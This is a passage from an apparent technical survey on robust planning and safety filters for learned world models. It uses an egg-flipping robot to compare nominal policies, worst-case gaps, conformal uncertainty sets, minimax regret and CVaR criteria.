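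The gap can come close to 2 at a small radius if the task is long enough. Suppose γ = 0.9999 and the nominal chance of a drop with the loose grip is one in a million per step. The loose grip then has a nominal value of 0.98, while a tight grip keeps the margin at 0.97, so the loose grip is again the nominal policy. A radius of 0.01 lets the adversary raise the chance of a drop to about 0.16% per step, which lowers the loose grip's value to −0.88 and makes the gap 1.85. Therefore, no bound that holds for all tasks and discount factors can be much below 2 at this radius.

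### Lower bounds for cumulative reward

The gap in return has no fixed limit, since a policy can lose reward at every step. Panaganti and Kalathil prove that a nominal policy's gap can grow in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), which is as fast as the largest possible return grows.

The example has two states and two actions, left and right. Going left from the starting state gives a reward of 0. Going right gives a reward of −100γ/99 and leads to the other state, where going right again gives a reward of 1. Under the nominal model, the machine then stays there and receives 1 at every step, so the nominal policy always goes right. Under the only other plausible model, the machine returns to the start after receiving 1, and the cycle repeats. Each round trip then has a total discounted reward of −γ/99, so the nominal policy's worst-case return is −γ/(99(1 − γ²)). The robust policy goes left and gets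 0.

The gap is at least γ/(198(1 − γ)), which grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ) but has a very small constant, 1/198. With γ = 0.99, the nominal policy loses about 0.5 in the worst case and earns 98 if the nominal model is right. The robust policy earns 0 either way. Few designers would give up 98 to avoid a loss of 0.5, so the example is weak support for robust policies, although Panaganti and Kalathil present it as a formal argument for them.

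The construction also needs some adjustment to fit their setting. The cost lies outside the range of 0 to 1 that they assume for rewards, but shifting and rescaling the rewards fixes this and only roughly halves the gap. A KL radius is a bigger obstacle, because no finite radius includes an adverse model with a transition that has zero probability under the nominal model. The nominal model would first have to give that transition some small probability.

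Dong, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Online Policy Optimization for Robust MDP*, argue that a nominal policy can do worse than choosing actions at random. In their example, one action leads to a total reward of 1 with probability p, which is above one half, and −1 otherwise. The other action leads to 1 or −1 with equal probability. With p = 0.6, the nominal policy always takes the first action, and its expected total is 0.2. If the adversary lowers that action's chance of success to 0.4, the expected total falls to −0.2, while choosing between the two actions with equal probability gives −0.1.

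But this adversary worsens only the action the nominal policy chooses. If it can also independently lower the other action's chance of success by 0.2, that action is worth −0.4 and random choice is worth −0.3. The nominal policy is then the best of the three and has zero gap. Dong and colleagues state their claim for a general uncertainty set, but it fails for this rectangular set, which allows each action the same deviation.

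The claim can hold when the actions share a budget. Suppose the adversary can move at most 0.2 of probability from success to failure, split between the two actions in any way. Against the nominal policy, it shifts all 0.2 on the first action and brings the total to −0.2. The random policy takes each action only half the time, so the adversary can bring its total only to −0.1. No policy can guarantee a higher total, so the nominal policy has a gap of 0.1.

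These figures also apply to safety values if we ignore discounting and assume that the margin starts at 1, stays at 1 after a success and drops permanently to −1 after a failure. Panaganti and Kalathil's growing gap doesn't apply, because their machine can lose something on every round trip, whereas repeating a failure can't lower the minimum margin any further.

### When a nominal policy loses nothing

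A nominal policy has zero gap if it still has the highest value after uncertainty lowers the policies' values. In the example with independent deviations, both actions lost 0.4, so their order didn't change. The order can also stay the same when the losses differ. With a radius of 0.0001, the loose grip loses 0.08 and the tight grip loses nothing, but the loose grip still has the higher value.

One can bound the gap of a nominal policy without computing the robust policy. If g is the model that is worst for the nominal policy, then the gap, as for any policy, is at most the value of the best policy under g minus the value of the nominal policy under g. The gap is therefore zero if the nominal policy is the best policy under g. For the loose grip at a radius of 0.001, the best alternative under g is the tight grip, and the bound of 0.13 equals the actual gap.

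The nominal policy also has zero gap if it leads every policy that behaves differently by at least 2κ under the nominal model. It can lose at most κ and the other policies can each gain at most κ, so none can overtake it. When F contains the nominal model, the other policies can't gain anything, so a lead of κ is enough. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.001, the required lead is 0.80 in the general case and 0.40 when F contains the nominal model, or about 0.13 with the path bound.

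Leads of this kind are rare in robotics. The egg robot can tilt its hand by any amount within a range, so some policies differ only slightly from the nominal one and have almost the same nominal value. The result is more useful for ruling out policies. Those with nominal values far below the best can't be robust, so a designer looking for a better worst case can restrict the search to policies whose nominal value is within κ, or within the path bound, of the best.

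If a designer can tolerate a small gap, the nominal policy may be good enough even without such a lead. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that, for long-run average reward, some nominally optimal policy always has a worst-case average that falls short of the best possible by at most a quantity called the perturbation scale. If the tolerance is larger than that scale, a designer can solve the nominal problem and choose a suitable solution. The choice matters because policies that tie under the nominal model may not be equally robust. The bounds for safety values hold for every nominally optimal policy, though a robust tie-breaker may still give a smaller gap.

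A large fall in value does not always mean a large gap, as the fast tilt showed at a radius of 0.092. In a numerical example by Goyal and Grand-Clement, the nominal policy's reward fell from 100 to 92.21 in the worst case over one uncertainty set and to 88.56 over another. A robust policy computed for the first set lost practically no reward under the nominal model, where it still earned 100.00. For the second set, the robust policy's nominal reward ranged from 97.81 to 99.28 across three settings.

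### What linear control adds

Control engineers have long argued about nominal optimization, mostly for linear systems, in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and the controller's command, plus noise. The controller minimizes the long-run average of a quadratic cost, which penalizes large states and commands. In *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Mania, Tu and Recht (2019) compare their results with Doyle's 1978 finding that a controller that is optimal for its model may have no guaranteed stability margin when it has to estimate the state from noisy measurements.

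His example has two state variables. The optimal controller uses a gain k to turn the estimated state into a command and a gain h to correct the estimate after each measurement. If the real actuator responds m times as strongly as the model predicts, stability requires

1 + (1 − m)kh > 0, or m < 1 + 1/(kh).

When the gains k and h are both 10, an actuator more than 1% too strong makes the system unstable, and the cost grows without limit. Penalizing the state more heavily or expecting more noise increases the gains and makes the margin even smaller.

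With both gains set to 5, the same system stays stable until the actuator is 4% too strong. If the uncertainty set contains only the nominal actuator and one that is 2% too strong, the nominal controller, with gains of 10, has an infinite worst-case cost. The controller with gains of 5 has a finite one, so the nominal controller's gap is infinite. Using safety values would limit the gap to 2, but a robot that lost its balance would still have failed.

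Mania and colleagues reach a much more favorable conclusion for small model errors. They show that the performance gap between the nominal controller and the best controller for the real system grows at most in proportion to e², where e is the error in the model's parameters. Dean and colleagues' earlier guarantee for a robust controller is proportional to e. Since e shrinks roughly as 1/√N with N samples, the bound for the nominal controller shrinks as 1/N, compared with 1/√N for the robust one.

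The gap grows with the square of the model error because the cost is flat around its minimum. A small model error e changes the controller by an amount proportional to e, and near the optimum that change raises the cost by an amount proportional to e².

The bound is consistent with Doyle's result because it holds only when e is small enough, and how small depends on the system. Mania and colleagues point out that a guaranteed margin would have to hold for every system, whereas their constants measure how much error each system tolerates. They also acknowledge that the error must be much smaller for them to guarantee stability with the nominal controller than with the robust one, and they consider robustness important when errors are moderate.

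*Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) improves the guarantee for robust control to 1/N as well, so part of its apparent disadvantage came from the earlier analysis. The nominal controller still has the better constant when data are plentiful, but the amount of data it needs before the guarantee applies grows as the tenth power of a number that measures how costly the system is to control. Robust control often needs much less data before its guarantee applies. The paper's robust controller minimizes the largest regret over the plausible systems, however, so the result doesn't directly concern policies with the best worst-case cost.

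Even in Doyle's setting, where measurements are noisy, the nominal approach may be hard to beat given enough data. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (2026) derives a lower bound on the extra cost of any controller learned from a fixed set of recordings. Its results suggest that the extra cost of nominal design shrinks at the best possible rate as the data grow.

The gap can also be small when the value is nearly flat around the nominal optimum. Suppose the nominal value of tilting at speed a is 0.8 − (a − 1)², and the worst plausible dynamics subtract a further 0.1a. The nominal speed of 1 then guarantees 0.7, while the best worst-case speed, 0.95, guarantees 0.7025. The nominal policy loses 0.1 in value, but its gap is only 0.0025 because slowing down slightly would barely help. Doubling the adversary's effect would quadruple the gap. These results depend on the value changing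 smoothly with the action, which it does not do when the only choice is between a fast and a slow tilt. In that case, once the adversary has reversed the order of the two tilts, the gap grows in direct proportion to any further loss.

The results on learning also assume that the model error shrinks as data accumulate. For the egg robot, part of the uncertainty comes from unmeasured friction, which varies from one spatula to the next. More recordings would improve the robot's estimate of how often each outcome occurs, but the robot couldn't use them to determine how oily the next spatula is. A radius that has to cover this variation may not shrink with more data, so the nominal policy's gap may not shrink either.

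## How the choice of plausible dynamics changes the gap

A policy's gap is defined relative to an uncertainty set. As a designer enlarges the set, the gap can rise and then fall, even though every policy's worst-case value only falls. With the two tilts, for example, let the total variation radius be δ, so that the adversary can move probability δ to a failure with value −1. The fast tilt's good outcome is worth 1, so moving probability δ from it to failure lowers the tilt's value by 2δ. Its worst case is therefore 0.8 − 2δ, with a minimum of −1. The slow tilt's only outcome is worth 0.5, so its worst case is 0.5 − 1.5δ.

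| Share δ | Worst case, fast | Worst case, slow | Gap, fast | Gap, slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | −0.8 | −0.7 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −1 | −0.85 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

When the set of plausible dynamics grows, a policy's gap changes by the drop in its own worst-case value minus the drop in the best achievable worst-case value. Up to δ = 0.6, the fast tilt, which is the nominal choice, is also the best in the worst case, so the two drops are equal and its gap stays at zero. Between 0.6 and 0.9, the fast tilt's worst-case value falls faster than the slow tilt's, so its gap grows. Beyond 0.9, the fast tilt's worst-case value can't fall any further while the slow tilt's keeps falling, so the gap closes. At δ = 1, both tilts are certain to fail in the worst case,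 so all policies are equally bad and have zero gap.

In this example, the fast tilt has a gap only when neither tilt guarantees a positive value, so a designer who cares only about positive guarantees has no reason to give up the nominal policy. With a KL radius, the order of the tilts changed at 0.092, where both still guaranteed 0.5, so the gap depends on the shape of the set of plausible dynamics as well as its size.

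The fast tilt's gap also rises and then falls as a KL radius grows, if the slow tilt again has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping the egg. The gap grows from about 0.07 at a radius of 0.154 to about 1.2 at 2.3, then shrinks to zero at 13.8, where the adversary can make both tilts certain to fail.

### Building the set from recorded data

The egg robot's world model has an encoder, which infers the state from camera images, and a dynamics model, which predicts the next state before the next image arrives. Training reduces the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and the prediction. Seo and Bajcsy use the same divergence to decide which other predictions are plausible.

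This choice lets the adversary move the next state further where the model predicts more spread. If the prediction is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in some direction, shifting its mean by m produces a divergence of m²/(2σ²), so a radius of ε allows a shift of up to σ√(2ε).

The KL ball alone is too permissive because a learned model can give substantial probability to states that correspond to no physical situation, and an adversary searching for low safety values will exploit them. The set therefore also limits the probability of unfamiliar next states. Seo and Bajcsy train a separate network to score how unusual each state is, and they treat states with scores above a threshold as unfamiliar.

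They choose this threshold and the KL radius by conformal prediction, a statistical method that ranks errors on data held out from training. The error that determines the radius is the divergence between what the encoder infers after the next image and what the model predicted before it. Successive errors in one trajectory depend on each other, so the procedure keeps only the largest error from each trajectory. With n trajectories and a tolerated miss rate α, the radius is the k-th smallest of these maxima, where

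k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉.

For the toy car, n is 1,000 and α is 0.01, so k is 991 and the radius is the tenth-largest maximum.

This procedure can produce a surprisingly large set for the two tilts. Suppose the model gives the fast tilt a 10% chance of flipping the egg, and the encoder recognizes a flip with certainty. The error for a trajectory with a flip is then log(1/0.1), or about 2.303. If about 10% of the calibration trajectories contain a flip and α is 0.01, the radius must be at least 2.303, which is the smallest radius at which the set includes dynamics where the fast tilt is certain to flip the egg.

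Covering individual outcomes in this way makes sense if a hidden cause, such as an oily spatula, determines the outcome and could be present every time, but it is very cautious if flips fail independently by chance.

### What the coverage guarantee means

The guarantee assumes that the calibration trajectories and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. The new trajectory's largest error is then equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 trajectories' largest errors, apart from ties. The chance that it lies within the radius is at least k/(n + 1), which is 991/1001 for the car, or just over 99%. If the largest error lies within the radius, so do all the others, so the guarantee covers every step of the new trajectory at once, over the length used in calibration.

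The 99% is an average over both the calibration data and the new trajectory. A designer calibrates once and then keeps the radius, which may be too small if the calibration data was unusually easy to predict. If the trajectories are independent draws from one distribution, Seo and Bajcsy show that the coverage of the chosen radius follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution, assuming no ties. For the car, about 95% of calibration sets therefore give at least 98.4% coverage.

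The egg robot has 50 calibration trajectories, so the rank k can't exceed 50, and the lowest miss rate the method can guarantee is 1/51, or about 2%. Even with the largest recorded error as the radius, one calibration set in twenty gives coverage below about 94%.

An average guarantee also doesn't ensure coverage for any particular state or spatula. If 1% of trajectories involve an oily spatula, the set could miss the actual transitions in all of them and still achieve 99% coverage. The egg may be most likely to flip in those trajectories. A designer who needs coverage for oily spatulas would have to calibrate separately on enough trajectories that involve them.

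The guarantee for the filter that screens out unfamiliar states is weaker still. It limits how often the filter rejects a state like those in the training data, but a filter that accepted everything would also satisfy it. Whether the filter rejects impossible states depends on how well the network learned to score them.

The adversary can also weaken coverage. During training, it steers imagined trajectories toward failure, and after several steps they may reach states that are rare in the calibration data, which come from recordings of the robot. Seo and Bajcsy acknowledge that the guarantee may not hold as well in those states.

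The robot's own safety policy can cause the same problem. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) point out that exchangeability can fail once a filter intervenes if the calibration data contain no recovery manoeuvres. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) addresses this at each policy update by calibrating a radius for the current policy and adding a bound on how much the next policy could shift the errors. The larger radius preserves the guarantee but makes the policy more cautious.

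### Wrong sets on the simulated car

Seo and Bajcsy tested their set on the toy car, whose true dynamics they knew. They used a standard numerical method, on a grid with 50 points for each of the car's three state variables, to find the states from which the worst disturbance can force a crash. They compared these states with those that a trained safety value classified as unsafe. A false positive is a safe state classified as unsafe, and a false negative is an unsafe state classified as safe.

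One version of the car has the steering flips described earlier. In the other, the car drives at 1 metre per second, and a disturbance changes its velocity by up to 0.3 metres per second along each axis. In the table, FP is the percentage of safe states classified as unsafe, and FN is the percentage of unsafe states classified as safe.

| Uncertainty set | Flips, FP | Flips, FN | Velocity, FP | Velocity, FN |
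|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated KL radius, with filter | 3.7 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 6.6 |
| Half the radius | 1.1 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 27.1 |
| Double the radius | 12.6 | 2.2 | 73.3 | 0.7 |
| No filter for unfamiliar states | 38.1 | 0.1 | 75.9 | 0.0 |
| Euclidean distance instead of KL | 79.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 25.0 |

Halving the radius leaves out plausible disturbances, so the car treats many dangerous states as safe. Doubling it makes the car treat more safe states as unsafe, including almost three quarters of them with velocity disturbances. The calibrated radius avoids both extremes, but it isn't best for every purpose. With steering flips, doubling the radius cuts false negatives from 4.6% to 2.2%, and a designer who worries mainly about crashes might accept 12.6% false positives in return.

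Seo and Bajcsy also calibrated the Euclidean set, which contains the states within a given distance of the predicted next state. It was far too cautious for steering flips and far too optimistic for velocity disturbances. They attribute these errors to the fact that distance doesn't track the dynamics, since a vector close to the prediction may represent a physically impossible state and a likely next state may be far from it. A coverage target therefore doesn't determine how cautious the resulting policy will be.

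A further test with steering flips replaced the adversary with a helper that chose the most favorable dynamics in the set. The correct safety value is then that of a car whose steering never flips. The false negative rate was 5.9% with the calibrated set and 31.8% without the filter, because the unfiltered helper chose impossible transitions that let the car escape a crash. The filter therefore reduces unrealistic optimism as well as unrealistic pessimism.

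These tests measure whether the safety value has the right sign, so they don't reveal the policy's gap.

### Sets that vary with the state or over time

A single bound on the model's error must be large enough for the states where the model is least accurate. *Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics* shows how restrictive this can be on a simulated pendulum that must stay within 0.6π radians of upright for 0.7 seconds. With a model learned from 300 samples, applying the same 95%-coverage conformal bound in every state left no safe states. State-dependent bounds based on the disagreement among five neural networks gave a usable safe set that lay entirely within the true one. However, these bounds have no coverage guarantee, so the result may not carry over to other systems.

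Cao and Bansal instead adjust the radius of the set while the robot is moving. At each step, their method measures the prediction error, which is the distance between the predicted state and the one inferred from the new image. The radius, which has a fixed maximum, tends to grow after an error larger than its current value and to shrink after a smaller one. The filter then uses the lowest nominal safety value within that radius of the next predicted state.

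In one test, a simulated car entered a slippery region where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. A score based on disagreement among models stayed low even as the car crashed, because the models all made the same wrong prediction. The prediction error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the region, and the filter steered the car away in time. Recognizing unfamiliar states therefore cannot replace checking predictions against what happens.

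Without the fixed maximum, the long-run miss rate approaches its target even if the trajectories are not exchangeable. With Cao and Bansal's target of 20% and step size of 0.05, the observed rate is within 17/T of the target after T steps. At fifteen steps a second, this bound falls to ten percentage points after about 11 seconds, but the misses could still all occur just before a failure.

Their method also keeps the nominal safety policy and changes only when it takes over, so it can't reduce that policy's gap.

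### Choosing the size by its effect on decisions

A designer can't use the gap to decide how large to make the set of plausible dynamics. The exact robust policy has zero gap at every radius, so minimizing the gap would not single out any radius. The designer needs some other standard, such as performance in tests or the losses from unnecessary caution.

Panaganti and Kalathil tried the first approach on a game about crossing a slippery frozen lake. They computed a robust policy for each of sixteen radii, from 0.1 to 1.6, and played 1,000 games with different probabilities of random moves. The policy for a radius of 1.2 won most often. They describe the radius as a total variation distance, which can't exceed 1, so a radius of 1.2 would allow every possible transition. The result makes more sense if their program used the sum of absolute differences, which is twice the total variation distance,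 so that 1.2 would correspond to a radius of 0.6.

Another option is to fix the chance of accepting a failure and compare how many safe actions different filters refuse. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) does this for three filters on a visual navigation task. The filter with a separate encoder trained only on safety labels refused the fewest safe actions and reached the most goals. If a learned state describes a safe and an unsafe situation the same way, no threshold can separate them. A better state representation can therefore make a filter less cautious without weakening the guarantee.

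Choosing the shape of the set can help in a similar way. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) derives a bound that relates the performance given up for robustness to the quality of the predictions and the geometry of the set. *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) presents a method that learns a shape to reduce the worst-case loss of the resulting decision, then recalibrates the set on separate data. In the paper's illustration, three sets all cover 85% of outcomes, but the learned set has a lower worst-case loss because it extends less in the directions where losses are high.

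This could be dangerous in a safety filter. The fast tilt flips the egg 10% of the time under the nominal model, so a set with 85% coverage can leave out every flip. The tilt's worst case would then look excellent, even though the risk of a flip had not changed. If failures are rare, the tolerated miss rate must be lower than the failure rate to keep the set from excluding them all.

Zhou and Zhu (2025), in *Calibrating Decision Robustness via Inverse Conformal Risk Control*, let the designer see the consequences before choosing a size. For each size, their method computes the robust decision and uses calibration data to bound two averages: how often the outcome falls outside the set, and how much the decision loses compared with the best one for the outcome that occurred. If no loss can exceed B, the bound is

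[n/(n + 1)] × (average loss on the calibration data) + B/(n + 1).

The last term allows for the largest possible loss in the new case. If 4 of 50 outcomes fall outside the set, the bound on the miss rate is 4/51 + 1/51, or about 9.8%. The bound holds on average over calibration sets, again assuming exchangeability.

A designer who picks a size after seeing these estimates can't rely on them, because the chosen size may look good partly by chance. Zhou and Zhu therefore use half the data to choose the size and the other half to estimate its miss rate and loss. In their experiments on four standard optimization problems, rules that aimed for 95% coverage rarely missed an outcome but led to decisions with high losses. Allowing more misses gave a better balance between misses and losses for the preferences they considered.

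To apply this to the egg robot, we would need to know what the best policy could have achieved with each egg and spatula, which is feasible in a simulator but hard in a kitchen. The average loss also gives little weight to rare failures. If a small set leads to one extra dropped egg in a hundred, at a loss of 2 each, those drops add only 0.02 to the average. A larger set that prevents the drops but loses 0.05 in clearance every time would have a worse average, although most people would prefer it.

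## Regret, averages and other ways to compare policies

Zhou and Zhu measure a decision's loss against the best decision for the outcome that occurred. One can judge a policy in a similar way, by comparing it under each model with the best policy for that same model. Its worst-case regret is the largest of these losses:

R(π, z) = max over f in F of [ max over π′ of V_f(π′, z) − V_f(π, z) ].

In the earlier example of policies A to D, A has the highest value under the nominal model (0.9), and B and C tie for the highest value under the adverse model (0.2). A policy's loss under each model is the highest value under that model minus the policy's own value.

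| Policy | Loss, nominal model | Loss, adverse model | Worst-case regret | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| C | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

D has the least regret but a positive gap, while C has no gap but the most regret.

The two quantities have almost the same name in the literature. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, look for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret and describe this as optimizing "worst-case sub-optimality". Seo and Bajcsy call the gap "worst-case suboptimality". A reader who confuses the two could think policy C has zero regret when its regret is 0.7.

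The gap never exceeds worst-case regret. Let g be the model that is worst for π, so that J(π, z) = V_g(π, z). No policy's worst case is better than its value under g, and therefore

G(π, z) = max over π′ of J(π′, z) − V_g(π, z)
≤ max over π′ of V_g(π′, z) − V_g(π, z) ≤ R(π, z).

A proof that a policy's regret is at most 0.1 therefore also proves that its gap is at most 0.1. The reverse doesn't hold, as C shows. For the nominal policy, the 2κ bound from the KL radius applies to regret as well as the gap, since every policy's value stays within κ of its nominal value. The argument that halves the bound for the gap doesn't work for regret, because another policy may gain value under the model where regret is measured.

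A designer who minimizes regret avoids discovering later that another policy would have done much better, while one who minimizes the gap secures the best available guarantee. The difference is clearest when no policy can do well in one of the models. Suppose the designer adds a third model in which the spatula is broken and every policy has a value of −0.8. All four worst-case values fall to −0.8 and all four gaps fall to zero, so the gap no longer separates A from B. The regrets don't change, because no policy could have done better with a broken spatula. Rigter and colleagues prefer regret because they find worst-case planning too conservative, and this example supports their view.

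Regret has its own weakness in safety problems because it measures only differences in value. Suppose a robot has only two policies to choose from. The bold policy has values of 0.9 and −0.05 under two models, and the careful one has values of 0.5 and 0.05. The bold policy's regret is 0.1 and the careful policy's is 0.4. If the dynamics are deterministic, minimizing regret means accepting an avoidable failure under the second model in exchange for extra clearance under the first.

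### Why regret is harder to compute

With a rectangular set, a designer can compute both terms of the gap by solving the robust Bellman equation once for the best policy and once for the policy under review. Regret instead compares two policies under a single model, which the adversary chooses to be bad for one and good for the other. If both policies take the same action in some state, they face the same dynamics there, and a distribution that lowers one policy's value may lower the other's just as much. The adversary's best choice in that state then depends on its choices in other states, so its problem can no longer be solved separately for each state.

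Song and Marrero (2026), in *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty*, prove that for cumulative reward and a rectangular set, it is NP-hard to decide whether a policy's regret exceeds a given limit under some model in the set. This holds even when the rewards are known and the policy prescribes a single action in each state. Their proof encodes the problem of splitting a network into two parts with many links between them, so that the policy's regret exceeds the limit exactly when a split with enough links exists.

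Checking only the extreme models can miss the largest regret. When the plausible distributions for one action form a polygon, the lowest expected value is always at a corner, because an expectation is linear in the probabilities. But regret is the difference between two policies' values, each of which can be nonlinear in the probabilities, so it can be largest at an interior point. In a three-state example from Song and Marrero, the regret is about 1.63 at an interior point and at most 1.43 at the corners.

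Rigter and colleagues originally reported an exact and efficient algorithm for rectangular sets, but Rigter (2022) withdrew that claim in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. The algorithm let the adversary pick one model for the present step and another for later steps, but it took the best achievable future value from the present step's model, so it compared the policy with a benchmark from the wrong model. Rigter now describes the method as approximate and notes that Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016) had already proved hardness in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*.

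An easily computed upper bound on a policy's regret is the highest value any policy reaches under any model, minus the policy's own worst-case value. For D this gives 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, eight times its actual regret, because 0.9 and 0.1 come from different models. Song and Marrero tried this bound and a tighter one on 432 synthetic problems with independent uncertainty. They certified that a policy met the regret limit in 64 problems using the simple bound, and in 23 more using the tighter one. In 244 of the other 345, they proved that no policy could meet the limit. A rectangular adversary can favor different actions in different models so freely that no single policy stays close to the best in all of them.

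### Regret limits in treatment plans and rescue missions

Low regret is easier to achieve when the unknowns are linked across years. Song and Marrero's main application is treating high blood pressure in US adults aged 40 to 60. For each year and state of health, their plan lists several acceptable drug combinations, from which doctor and patient choose. Whatever they choose over the years, the expected loss compared with the best plan for the same forecast must be at most 0.03 quality-adjusted life-years, or about eleven days in full health. The forecasts of blood pressure and two cholesterol measures are uncertain, but each measure stays on the same side of its central forecast in every year, so the family of models is not rectangular.

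About 32.0 million adults in the population have more than one admissible treatment at some point. Song and Marrero certified a plan with real choices for 93.6% of them. For another 3.4% they proved that no plan meets the limit, and for 2.2% they could not determine whether one does. When they built the lists from the central forecast alone, only 0.2% of the adults had a plan that met the limit under every forecast. The rejected plans had a median loss of 0.30 years in the worst of the 27 forecasts tested.

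That last comparison doesn't show that the best nominal treatment loses this much, because a plan fails if any sequence of choices it permits exceeds the limit. The certified plans do seem to lose little, though. Under the central forecast, even the worst choices they permit lose an average of 0.0067 years, or about two and a half days, compared with the best nominal plan. All these numbers are model predictions, not patient outcomes.

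A second medical example, a sepsis simulator, illustrates how assuming independence can weaken a guarantee. Ten models represent the patient's unknown diabetes status and glucose level. One policy loses less than 4.45 on the simulator's reward scale under all ten. When Song and Marrero replaced the ten models with independent intervals that contain them, their simple bound could not certify any policy for a loss limit below 26.41.

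Preparing more than one policy also reduces regret if the designer learns the true model before choosing. With both A and B ready, the designer has no regret under either model. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) studies this option for finite lists of models. For example, a rescue team may be able to rehearse only a few plans before it learns which roads are blocked.

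Finding the best set of policies is NP-hard, even when the set contains only one. Lutz and colleagues show this with a logic puzzle in which each model represents one condition and each action assigns "true" or "false" to a variable. A policy with zero regret exists exactly when some assignment satisfies all the conditions. On their benchmarks, adding a second policy reduced regret the most, and it eliminated regret entirely in a power-management task and a frozen-lake game. The egg robot could similarly choose between a policy for slippery surfaces and one for sticky surfaces if it could tell which to load by tipping the spatula.

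### Improving on a policy already in use

A company that already runs a policy may care less about the best possible policy than about not making things worse. Petrik and colleagues look for the largest improvement over the existing policy, π_B, that holds in every model:

max over π of min over f in F of [ V_f(π, z) − V_f(π_B, z) ].

The original definition uses cumulative reward, but it works equally well for safety values. The existing policy, π_B, scores zero against itself, so the best score is never negative. If the model set F contains the actual dynamics, the chosen policy cannot do worse than π_B. Replacing π_B with the best policy for each model turns the problem into minimizing worst-case regret.

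A cruder test accepts a new policy only if its worst case is at least as good as the existing policy's best case. Petrik and colleagues point out that this test is too strict because the two cases can come from different models. If the existing policy is B, with values of 0.5 and 0.2 under the two models, B fails the test against itself. A policy with values of 0.6 and 0.3 also fails, even though it is better than B by 0.1 under both models.

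Randomizing can help when the goal is a guaranteed improvement over an existing policy, unlike in the search for the best worst case over a rectangular set. In an example by Petrik and colleagues, the existing policy earns 2 under one model and 1 under another. One alternative earns 3 and 1, and another earns 2 and 2. Neither improves on the existing policy under both models, but choosing between them with a fair coin gives an expected improvement of one half under either model.

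Computing the guaranteed improvement is again NP-hard, even for a fixed policy and a rectangular set. This difficulty disappears if the designer knows exactly how the system behaves under the existing policy. That policy then has the same value in every model, so the policy with the best worst case also has the largest guaranteed improvement. The slow tilt is such an existing policy, with a value of 0.5 throughout the KL set. At a radius of 0.044, switching from it to the fast tilt guarantees an improvement of 0.1. As a practical approximation, Petrik and colleagues treat the existing policy's dynamics as known, because most of the data usually come from running that policy.

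Comparing a new policy with the existing one sets a low standard if the existing policy is poor. If the robot now drops most of its eggs, a large guaranteed improvement may still leave it dropping many.

### Averages over models

A designer who can assign probabilities to the models can rank policies by their average value. With equal probabilities, A, B, C and D average 0.25, 0.35, 0.2 and 0.45. D has the highest average when the probability of the adverse model is between one sixth and three quarters. A is better below that range, and B is better above it. Average regret gives the same ranking, because under each model every policy's regret is measured from the same best value.

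Averaging has the advantage of taking likelihood into account. With margins of 1 and −1, the average also determines the overall chance of failing, which is often what a designer most wants to know.

Averaging the models first and then finding the best policy for the result can discard useful information. At the fork, for example, every policy earns 2.37 under the averaged model, but a machine that learns from its first turn earns 4.29 on average under either of the original models. Lutz and colleagues tested policies optimized for an averaged model. In a taxi task, such a policy had a worst-case regret of 35.4, when the lowest possible for a single policy without memory or randomization was 12.5. In the power-management task, the averaged-model policy had the lowest possible worst-case regret for that kind of policy.

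Song and Marrero object that both the average and the worst-case value can favor a policy that is far from the best under some model. Both objections apply to the four policies. If the adverse model has a probability of 10%, A has the highest average but falls 0.6 short of the best policy when that model is true. The worst-case value permits C, which falls 0.7 short when the nominal model is true.

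### The worst share of outcomes

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst share α of outcomes. It equals the ordinary average at α = 1 and approaches the worst outcome as α approaches 0. For the fast tilt under the nominal model, the worst fifth of outcomes contains as many failures as successes, so the CVaR at α = 0.2 is 0. The slow tilt always gives 0.5, and it has the better CVaR whenever α is below 0.4.

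In *A Risk-Sensitive Finite-Time Reachability Approach for Safety of Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, Chapman, Lacotte and colleagues apply CVaR to the largest violation of a safety constraint along a path, which is the lowest margin with its sign reversed. They argue that planning against an adversary is often too cautious because natural disturbances aren't chosen to cause harm. Most storms, for example, don't cause major floods. Unlike a positive expected value, their criterion also limits the probability of failure. If the lowest margin averages at least zero over the worst 5% of paths, that probability is at most 5%.

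CVaR is a worst case over a set of distributions. It is the lowest expected value under any distribution that gives each outcome at most 1/α times its nominal probability. Rigter uses this fact to prove results about CVaR in sequential problems. At α = 1/3, the adversary may triple the fast tilt's 10% chance of a flip to 30%, which gives a value of 0.4. A designer who trusts the nominal model but considers only the worst third of outcomes therefore gets the same value as a risk-neutral designer who worries about an oily spatula.

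Over several steps, the result depends on whether the limit of 1/α applies to whole paths or to each step. Rigter illustrates this with two successive coin tosses that lead to four equally likely costs. The worst two paths cost 2 and 4, an average of 3. Taking the worst half at each step assumes that both tosses go badly, which costs 4. Applying the limit at each step corresponds to a rectangular set, so the robust Bellman equation applies and the best policy needs no memory, but the pessimism compounds. Applying it to whole paths is easier to interpret, but the best policy may have to remember the past.

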